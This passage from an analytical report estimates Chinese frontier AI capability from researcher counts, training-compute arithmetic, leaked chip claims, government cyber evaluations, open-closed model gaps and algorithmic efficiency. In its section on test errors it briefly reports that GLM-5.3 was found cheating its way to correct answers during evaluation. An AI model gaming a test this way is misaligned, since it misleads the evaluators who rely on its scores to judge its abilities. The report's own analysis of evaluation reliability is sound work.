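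A simpler explanation for the travel limits, which doesn't require a secret program, is that Beijing wants to keep commercially valuable technology and engineers from going to American companies. It had recently ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, and had reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving China. Bloomberg's sources said that the travel limits were not necessarily linked to that case, but that preventing technology leaks was a key goal.

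DeepSeek's papers are evidence against a large transfer of its staff. The approval requirement reached the company in early 2026, and all 31 of its core researchers were listed on the V4 paper that April. If Beijing had moved them to a secret laboratory, some of their names would probably have been missing from it, although a paper can credit people for work they did months earlier.

Names also disappear from author lists for ordinary reasons. DeepSeek listed 156 authors on its V2 paper in May 2024 but only 39 on a paper that June about a coding model, which was a smaller project. An analyst comparing the two lists would have found at least 117 names missing from the second. The V3 paper in December listed 197 authors.

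A Chinese researcher's absence from an American conference is just as ambiguous, because either government may be the reason. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long visa delays for Chinese researchers since 2018, and several engineers and researchers told them that US customs officers had confiscated and searched electronic devices.

A researcher's sudden move into a state laboratory would be more informative, but state affiliations alone are common. Zegart and Johnston linked 53 of the 211 DeepSeek authors they studied to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the large state research organisation, or one of its institutes. Treating that link as a warning sign would mean suspecting a quarter of them.

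Flyorov's inference was strong because researchers across a whole field had stopped publishing at once, just after a major discovery. The equivalent in AI would be a group of specialists in large-scale training who all stopped publishing within a few months and did not turn up at other companies. Even then, they might have joined a company that keeps its methods secret for commercial reasons, so an analyst would want further evidence, such as a matching building or chip purchase.

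### How well headcount predicts capability

Analysts disagree about who counts as relevant to frontier AI research. Scher reports estimates ranging from thousands of people, counting technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer and AI chip company employee. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure.

Even an exact count of a company's staff would be a weak guide to the quality of its models. DeepSeek's R1 paper lists 194 authors, only 18 of them as core contributors, and reports results on reasoning tasks comparable to those of OpenAI's o1. OpenAI's document on o1 lists 265. The two lists may not cover the same kinds of work, but an analyst could not have told from their lengths which model was better.

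Small groups can also produce important methods. According to research that Scher cites, developers came up with about half of the algorithmic innovations in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. No outsider could reliably find every group with that little equipment. Testing whether an idea still works in a large model, however, takes far more chips.

Headcount is more useful for ruling out a frontier program than for confirming one. A country with almost no experienced researchers would struggle to run such a program, however many chips it bought. China has so many leading researchers that this test rules out very little there.

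AI systems are weakening the link further by taking over some of the research. Scher expects them to do a substantial share of it within several years, and points out that they are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers. A simple formula shows the effect on an estimate:

total research work = work done by people ÷ (1 − share done by AI)

A laboratory with 200 researchers matches the output of about 267 people if AI does 25% of the work, and of 1,000 people if AI does 80%. Its author list could be identical in both cases. This calculation ignores the quality of the work and the chips needed for experiments, and Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of chips holds research back. But the AI systems doing research also run on chips, so as their share of the work grows, estimates of a rival's research workforce will depend more on how much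 compute the rival has and how good its unreleased models are.

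## Papers, model releases and tests of released models

A released model shows what a laboratory can produce more directly than counts of its chips or researchers do, because outsiders can give the model tasks and measure how many it completes. However, the developer decides how much of the model they can examine.

### What each kind of release offers

| What the developer provides | What outsiders can check | What they must take on trust |
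|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | Size, design and performance, on their own computers | How the developer trained the model, and on which chips |
| Access through a website or programming interface | Performance, while access lasts | The model's size, and whether every user gets the same version |
| A technical report | Whether its figures fit together | The figures themselves |
| A bare claim | Only whether it is plausible | Nearly everything |

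If relations broke down, downloaded weights would be the most useful of these sources, because a company can't recall them as it can close a foreign tester's account. Testing through a rival's interface also reveals the questions to the rival, which could give that account a weaker model. A tester who has the weights can also retrain the model to remove refusals that hide what it can do.

Developers can also choose when to release each part. Z.ai, a Beijing company, announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

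### Reconstructing training compute

With a detailed technical report, an analyst can estimate training compute without knowing anything about the building or the chips:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the model. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token, so only the parameters used for that token count as active.

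DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the model on which the company built R1. It gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The report also states that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Dividing the total by that time gives the average speed of each chip:

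3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2.788 × 10⁶ × 3,600) ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second

DeepSeek's reported chip hours imply that its H800s ran at about a third of their peak 16-bit speed, which is believable for a large training run. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, so the chips ran at about a sixth of that peak. If the company had reported only 500,000 hours, its chips would have had to run at nearly twice their 16-bit peak, and analysts would have had good reason to doubt the figure.

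The check can't catch every false figure. Anyone can count V3's parameters in the downloaded weights, but only DeepSeek knows the true numbers of training tokens and GPU-hours. If it had reported half the true figure for both, the calculation would have given the same utilisation.

The total also covers only the training run that produced the model, not experiments, failed runs, the computing used to generate training data, or staff work. DeepSeek valued the chip-hours at about $5.6 million and said that this excluded earlier research and experiments. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) suggests that the final run may account for a fifth or less of a program's computing. At one-fifth, the whole V3 program would have used about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

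The formula can also miss large improvements from post-training, the further training a base model receives after its initial run. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's description of the model, states that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. The formula therefore gives the same result for both. Yet Japan's AI Safety Institute found the newer model more than twice as good at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

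A developer can make estimates of training compute much less precise by leaving out one number. Moonshot disclosed that its Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters but not how many tokens it trained on. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham used another Chinese model's figure of 35 trillion tokens and estimated about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The simple formula gives 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with 20 trillion tokens, 2.2 × 10²⁵ with 35 trillion and 3.7 × 10²⁵ with 60 trillion. Even an exact total would not show how good the model is, because developers get different amounts of capability from the same amount of compute.

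### Two claims about training on Chinese chips

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, announced in 2026 that it had trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. If that is true, a Chinese company can complete a large training run without Nvidia's chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, but only about 48 billion are active on average. With Meituan's figure of 35 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the total for DeepSeek-V3. An analyst who used all 1.6 trillion parameters would overestimate the computing by a factor of 33.

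Meituan did not disclose how long the training took or what utilisation it achieved, so Tech Buzz China and Cunningham calculated the time by assuming 30% utilisation, which Huawei had reported for a run on about 6,000 Ascend chips. They also allowed for time lost to failures and delays. Their main estimate is 33 days on 50,000 chips, so they consider the claim technically feasible.

This does not confirm that Meituan used 50,000 chips, because by the same arithmetic 10,000 chips could have done the work in about five and a half months. Meituan's disclosure that each chip had less memory than the H800's 80 GB is more informative, because it rules out Huawei's 910C and 950 but fits the older 910B, which has 64 GB. Meituan also said that memory was the main bottleneck. It had little obvious reason to invent this weakness, although the evidence comes from the company itself.

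The second claim comes from a leaked transcript that spread online after DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spent about four hours answering investors' questions in July 2026. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. If the Huawei accelerators were all 910Cs, they would provide about 12,000 H100 equivalents, roughly a seventh of the capacity running at Horinger.

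Liang's four-to-one ratio is reasonable for some work but not for all of it. By raw computing speed, DeepSeek's allocation of 16,000 Ascends would match about 5,000 to 5,500 Nvidia chips if they were 910Cs, or 3,100 to 3,600 if they were 950s. For training, Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of eight to ten Ascends, so the allocation would equal 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s.

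The same analysis estimates that these chips could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly ran DeepSeek's smaller V4 model. Current demand is about 3 to 10 trillion, so the allocation could plausibly serve DeepSeek's customers. Training a model like Kimi K3 on 16,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips would take about five months under the same assumptions. The leak therefore doesn't establish that DeepSeek trained V4 on Huawei's chips from the start. Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Huawei's Ascend chips for "some" of the training, which could mean only post-training.

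A leak can reveal how many chips a company controls. But a founder seeking investment has a reason to make the supply sound secure, and an allocation may include chips that have not arrived. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek paused its next fundraising round and that the leak frustrated its founder, Liang. This makes the leaked transcript more likely to be genuine, but Liang's figures could still be inaccurate.

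### How governments test Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published tests of Chinese models since 2025. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the center's new name and lists evaluating "adversary" systems as one of the center's tasks.

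The latest assessment of a Chinese model in NIST's list of updates covers GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI found it in September 2026 to be the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a July test of GLM-5.3's predecessor, shows in detail how the center tests models.

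CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai had no control over what the testers received. The testers reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check for mistakes in the setup. They tested the American models with some safeguards switched off so that refusals would not lower their scores. The table shows five of the nine capability benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
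|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks from known software flaws | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| OTIS AIME 2025: advanced school mathematics | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% | 99.5% |

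The mathematics test is too easy to separate these models. The gaps are much wider on PortBench. CAISI wrote this test and has not made it public, so developers could not have trained their models on its questions. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

CAISI combines the benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task from which models solve which tasks. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten:

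ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points ÷ 400)

If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger should solve it about 91% of the time. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. It judged GLM-5.2 similar on cyber tasks to Opus 4.6, which was four months older than GLM-5.2.

CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights. They ran only selected cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders.

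K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 looked much stronger on the benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish. It beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of those 35 benchmarks, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. But in CAISI's earlier test, Opus 4.8 had scored 38.1% on ExploitBench, higher than K3's score.

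How a test is run can also affect the result. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint assessment, while CAISI had reported 21.4% (standard error 0.9 points) earlier that month. On the mathematics benchmarks, scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommended. Testers may therefore underestimate a rival's model if they know less about it than its developer does.

Some errors make a model look better than it is. Developers can train a model on a public benchmark's questions, or on so many similar ones that the score no longer reflects wider ability. Models can also cheat during a test. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 doing this. Tests of a model's ability also don't show whether that ability came partly from another company's model.

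### Why estimates of the gap differ

In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best public closed models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. These figures are compatible because Raschka used general benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, while Epoch AI compared cybersecurity scores and found GLM-5.3 to be the best open-weight model.

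Even for a single model, the estimated lag depends on the choice of benchmarks. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, used Artificial Analysis's index and put the same model 2.2 months behind.

When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, declared in a statement from NIST that "American AI dominates". Readers might therefore suspect CAISI of exaggerating the American lead, but its use of a private test may explain much of the difference between its estimate and smaller ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found a larger gap on private tests (eight to ten months) than on public ones (four to six). Private tests are probably the better guide to unfamiliar tasks, though people outside the testing organisation cannot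 check their questions.

The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the date of the comparison. The software developer Simon Willison reported that Artificial Analysis gave Moonshot's K3.1 Pro 55 points at launch, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. If the gap is defined as the time since a closed model first reached the open model's level, it grows by a month every month until a better open model appears. Measuring only on release days would miss this growth.

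It is also unclear whether the gap is shrinking. UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Estimates for general capability show no clear narrowing. Epoch AI (2026) found an average gap of four months since January, compared with around three in its October 2025 estimate.

The gap between open and closed models only approximates the gap between China and the United States, because a Chinese company may have a closed model that is better than any open one. The comparison also depends on which American models are counted. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, scored well above the other American models on ExploitBench, but Anthropic initially gave it only to selected users.

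### Models that outsiders have not seen

All these comparisons leave out models that companies use internally but have not released. An analyst who wants to compare the best models in each country has to adjust for them:

gap between best models = gap between released models + American internal lead − Chinese internal lead

A country's internal lead is how far its best unreleased model is ahead of its best released one. Suppose the best released American model is three months ahead of the best released Chinese model. If the internal lead is four months in the United States and one month in China, the real gap is six months. If it is one month in the United States and four months in China, there is no gap. Tests of released models provide little evidence about either country's internal lead.

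The uncertainty would grow if Chinese companies released less. In November 2026, Alibaba launched its flagship model, Qwen4-Max, without publishing the weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, but American testers can't do that with Qwen4-Max, and they would lose access if Alibaba closed their accounts. If Alibaba stopped offering the model abroad, outsiders would have little more than the company's claim that the model rivals the best American ones.

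### When silence is evidence

Flyorov, who inferred a secret bomb project from the missing fission papers, had a personal reason to notice their absence. In 1940, he and Konstantin Petrzhak had reported that uranium could split spontaneously, and physicists abroad should have responded to such an important result.

How strongly silence points to a secret program depends on how often people would go silent without one. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% chance that a secret program exists and assumes that such a program would cause silence 90% of the time. If silence would otherwise occur only 5% of the time, observing it raises the chance of a secret program to 67%. If ordinary business reasons would cause silence 60% of the time, the chance rises only to 14%. These percentages are invented, but the first case resembles physics in 1942 and the second resembles commercial AI today.

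AI companies may withhold weights or technical details for ordinary reasons, such as charging for access, keeping methods from competitors or preventing misuse. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes the release of open-weight models as a Chinese strategy that has entered a "monetization phase". That shift would explain Alibaba's decision without a secret state program. Moonshot may also have had ordinary reasons not to disclose K3's training tokens, so the omission is weak evidence of such a program.

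A halt in model releases would be more revealing if several competing Chinese companies stopped at about the same time, especially if they gave up revenue by doing so. Even then, the government might have ordered them to protect their technology without taking over their work. A company can also keep releasing good models while holding back a better one, so continued releases don't prove openness.

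Outsiders who correctly infer from a lack of published papers that a secret program exists still can't tell from it how advanced the program is. Flyorov was right that American physicists were working in secret, but he couldn't tell from the missing papers how close they were to a bomb. When he wrote to Stalin in April 1942, the Americans had not yet achieved a nuclear chain reaction.

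## Why equal compute can mean unequal capability

Chinese companies have between 5% and 14% of the world's AI computing, depending on whether the count includes smuggled and rented chips, yet their best released models are only months behind the best American ones. Outsiders may have undercounted the chips. Chinese laboratories may put a larger share of their chips into training, or part of their models' ability may come from distillation or theft. They may also have methods that get more capability from the same computing. Examining methods first makes sense because distillation and theft then only have to explain the remaining gap.

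### Effective compute

Analysts combine the amount of computing and the quality of the methods in one product:

effective compute (E) = training compute (C) × algorithmic efficiency (A)

If a laboratory needs only a third of the computing that the baseline method needs to reach the same capability, its A is 3.

Several other improvements look like efficiency from outside. Higher utilisation raises C by getting more operations out of the same chips, and cheaper hardware buys more C for the same money. Better training data raises A in most estimates, because they compare only operations and results, and it may account for a large part of the total. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares changes in model design and data from 2019 to 2025 and attributes most of the improvement to data, though it says it would be naive to conclude that the design work mattered much less.

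A model gives better answers when it works longer on each question. This takes more compute per answer but changes neither C nor A. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the move to such "reasoning" models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. A country with few chips could therefore match a rival's test scores and still be unable to serve as many users.

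Suppose efficiency improves sixfold a year. A laboratory whose methods are a year ahead of its rival's then gets as much effective compute from 10²⁵ FLOP as the rival gets from 6 × 10²⁵. A six-month lead would offset a 2.4-fold difference in compute, and a three-month lead a 1.6-fold difference.

A shortage of chips also costs less time than the raw ratio suggests, even when both sides have the same methods. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. Together with sixfold gains in efficiency, effective compute would grow about 25-fold a year:

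lag in years = ln(ratio of training compute) ÷ ln(25)

A laboratory with a seventh of the leader's training compute would be about seven months behind. If training compute stopped growing and only methods improved, the same shortage would put it 13 months behind. Chinese laboratories therefore do not need better methods than American ones to stay within several months of them, and roughly equal methods may be enough.

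### Measuring how fast methods improve

Nobody can observe A directly, so researchers measure how much capability has grown, subtract the part that extra computing explains, and attribute the rest to better methods.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on one capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. The scale lets them compare two models even if nobody has run both on the same test. They then assumed that capability rises steadily with the logarithm of training compute:

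capability = k × ln(C) + b

Here k is the benefit of more computing when the methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because each generation came in several sizes made with the same recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given capability fell by a factor of:

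exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 per year

This result depends heavily on which Llama generation provides k.

| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain in efficiency | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7× to 50× |

Ho and colleagues were more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Across the full range, a year's lead in methods is equivalent to anything from no extra compute to fifty times as much. Ho and colleagues also calculated a rate of about ninefold a year, with a range of 3 to 40, for the models with the best methods rather than the highest capability.

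The method also requires knowing each model's training compute, which many companies keep secret. If outsiders overestimate the compute used to train the newest models, they will underestimate how much of the improvement came from better methods.

Earlier estimates were mostly lower. A 2020 study found that the computing needed to match an early image-recognition model fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. A 2024 study of language models estimated a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists that study's rate, with the required computing halving every eight months, beside a 2025 guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about a fourfold gain a year.

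The sixfold figure may already be out of date. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before post-training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). More compute also lowers loss, so better methods may not explain the whole change. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI used only a small amount of text for the measurement (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

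These figures describe the whole field over time, but a government comparing two rivals needs to know how laboratories differ at one moment. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates that difference from 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It uses scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and accounts for each model's training compute and release period.

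DeepSeek came out 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft about 60 times. Those figures include any gains from stronger "teacher" models as well as from a company's own inventions. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, so an analyst who knows a laboratory's usual efficiency can still badly misjudge its next model.

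### Methods that work better at large scale

The formula E = C × A implies that a good method is equally useful to everyone. Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption by removing improvements from a small language model and measuring how much more compute the weaker version needed. Most single improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the replacement of an older design, reduced it 7.9-fold, although multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7-fold.

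They then compared that older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach an easy accuracy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If the trend held up to 2023 training budgets, the Transformer's advantage would be 352-fold. Adding other improvements brings the estimated total to 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that total comes from the move to Transformers and a later change in how developers split computing between larger models and more data.

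The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, over a thousand times fewer than DeepSeek-V3 uses for each token. The 352-fold figure is therefore a long extrapolation, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that it is sensitive to small errors in the measured trend.

If efficiency does grow with scale, a laboratory with fewer chips gains less from the same published method. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of this idea:

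capability index = training compute × (method quality or training compute, whichever is smaller)

With method quality at 10, a laboratory with 10 units of computing scores 100 on the index and one with 2 units scores 4, so a fivefold difference in computing produces a 25-fold difference in score. Doubling the quality of the methods would not raise either laboratory's score until it got more chips.

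Small experiments can also understate how much a method would help at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a method improves efficiency by only 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP but fourfold at 10²⁵ FLOP. A laboratory that could run only the smaller test might abandon the method.

This history probably exaggerates the handicap of Chinese laboratories today. They already use Transformers, and they train models at scales where the Transformer's advantage is enormous. Today's handicap depends more on whether the gains from the newest methods also vary with scale, but Gundlach and colleagues only studied innovations through 2023. They treat mixture-of-experts designs as a constant twofold gain over ordinary Transformers, which a smaller laboratory would get too.

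*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were adding compute at the time. A laboratory that expects to stay short of chips has a reason to look for methods that work at smaller scale.

### What Anthropic disclosed

In December 2026, outsiders learned that they had typically overestimated the training compute of Anthropic, one of the best-known American laboratories. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, revealed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. He also published Anthropic's pretraining loss in reply to OpenAI's disclosure.

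According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan wrote that better methods had accounted for most of the recent growth in capability. Kaplan also thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one training run.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the LessWrong forum, includes an outside estimate that was probably too high. The commenter Vladimir Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, partly by working back from the profit margin on running them. Given a disclosure, Nesov now thinks it likely that several of those models took less than 10²⁶, which would make the guess at least three times too high for them. To fit the disclosure, Nesov had to assume a smaller model, less training data for its size, lower utilisation and 16-bit rather than 8-bit arithmetic. These changes reduced the implied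 hardware from about 50,000 H100s to about 25,000.

Anthropic disclosed an upper limit on training compute for most of its models, not a figure for each, so its largest ones may have used more. It also has a policy interest in the disclosure, since it wants regulators to lower the threshold for their rules from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP. But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, but acknowledges that it can't see their data.

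At 30% utilisation, the chips running at Huawei's Horinger campus could in theory complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about 24 days with 8-bit arithmetic, or 48 days with 16-bit. That compute would not produce a model as capable as Claude unless the developer also had methods as good as Anthropic's.

Outsiders overestimated Anthropic's training compute even though it operates in a country with a free press, sells its models to the public and has published financial accounts. A Chinese laboratory leaves fewer records, so an analyst should expect errors of at least a factor of three, in either direction, when estimating the training compute of a model whose developer has published no details.

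Kaplan argued mainly about pretraining loss, but the same data show that pretraining can reveal little about the finished model. 机器之心 lists four OpenAI models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses Ho and colleagues' method.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
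| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 began with almost equally good base models, and post-training accounts for most of the difference between them. GPT-4.5 had a better base model than GPT-4o, o1 or o3, but it scored below o1 and o3. An analyst who had obtained OpenAI's pretraining figures and ranked the models by them would have put them in the wrong order.

### The DeepSeek shock

The best-known dispute about compute and capability began in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1. Commentators linked R1 to the $5.6 million that DeepSeek had reported as the cost of training V3, R1's base model. On January 27, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value as investors worried that AI companies would need far fewer chips.

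The $5.6 million covered only the final training run of DeepSeek's V3, and critics argued that the company had far more computing power than the figure suggested. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including weaker versions made for China.

The cost figure and the critics' estimate can both be true. A company can own chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars and use a few million dollars' worth of chip time on one run. In principle, 50,000 chips could have finished the reported run in about 56 hours.

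The reported figure is plausible as the cost of a single run, given the arithmetic in DeepSeek's report, but it never supported the claim that anyone could build a frontier laboratory for $6 million. The evidence that DeepSeek made an exceptional leap in efficiency is also weak. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, seven months before V3. At sixfold efficiency gains a year, a developer should have been able to match GPT-4o that December with about a third of the computing. Mertens and colleagues found that DeepSeek had a 2.3-fold advantage over small developers, which looks modest beside Microsoft's 60-fold advantage.

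Demand for chips did not fall as predicted. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

### What compute still buys

Anthropic's training runs seem small relative to its spending. At the speed and hourly price in DeepSeek's report, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $170 million, less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter. The rest pays for serving customers, testing ideas, generating training data and other training runs. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

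Experiments explain much of its importance, because researchers need chips to find out which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

rate of progress in methods ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

By this formula, a laboratory with equally good staff and a tenth of the research computing would improve its methods only about 35% as fast. The exponents are assumed, not measured. If AI systems did all the research, the amount of labour would also depend on the number of chips, so a laboratory with a tenth of the chips would improve its methods a tenth as fast.

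Mertens and colleagues give the strongest statistical case for compute, attributing 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. However, their data end in March 2025, and OpenAI never published the size or training data of GPT-4.5, the best-performing model in the data. If outsiders overestimated its compute, as they did for Anthropic's models, the result overstates the effect of compute.

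Kaplan disagrees with Mertens and colleagues partly because their work covers different years, and partly because Kaplan could see one company's actual figures. Kaplan's argument is more convincing for judging a single new model, but the total stock of chips is still a good guide to how many experiments and AI workers a rival can run and how many users it can serve.

### How quickly methods spread

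Equal methods would do much to explain why the gap between Chinese and American models is small, but only if good ideas reach both countries quickly. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 with a paper describing its own method. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* asks how DeepSeek seemed to catch up so fast with less training compute. Part of the answer may be that o1 showed competitors the approach worked, which kept them from using chips on less promising ones. Distillation may also have contributed.

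Ideas also spread through papers, downloadable models and people who change jobs. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared improvements increased effective compute 7.5-fold between the first and last periods in their data. Among models of modest ability, shared methods and company secrets contributed about equally to efficiency gains.

If laboratories stopped publishing and researchers stopped moving between them, followers would have to rediscover more. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that developers with small budgets would still catch up in the long run if some progress remained shared, though possibly much more slowly. Suppose two laboratories start with equally efficient methods, and the leader's methods become six times as efficient each year while its isolated rival's become three times as efficient. After two years, the leader would get four times as much capability, measured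 as effective compute, from the same computing.

The isolation might hurt the leader too. DeepSeek has published detailed accounts of its methods, while American laboratories usually keep even their training compute secret, so American researchers would lose a useful source. Outsiders in both countries would also find it harder to estimate A. If an analyst thought the methods of a rival that published nothing were improving between threefold and sixfold a year, the analyst's estimates of its effective compute would span a fourfold range after two years, even if the chip count were exact.

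## Distillation from a rival's models

Good methods can explain much of what Chinese laboratories achieve with few chips, but some of their models' ability may come from American models. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. This is not illegal in itself, and companies often distil their own large models into cheaper ones. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from distilling their models to build competing ones.

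### Four ways to learn from another model

The most direct form copies the teacher's output probabilities. At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 8%. The developer trains the student to produce the same distribution by minimising:

loss = −Σ p(token) × ln q(token)

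Here p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum covers every possible token. The student learns which answer is correct and which wrong answers are nearly right. Companies that sell access to a model normally don't provide all these probabilities, so between rivals this method works mainly with open-weight models.

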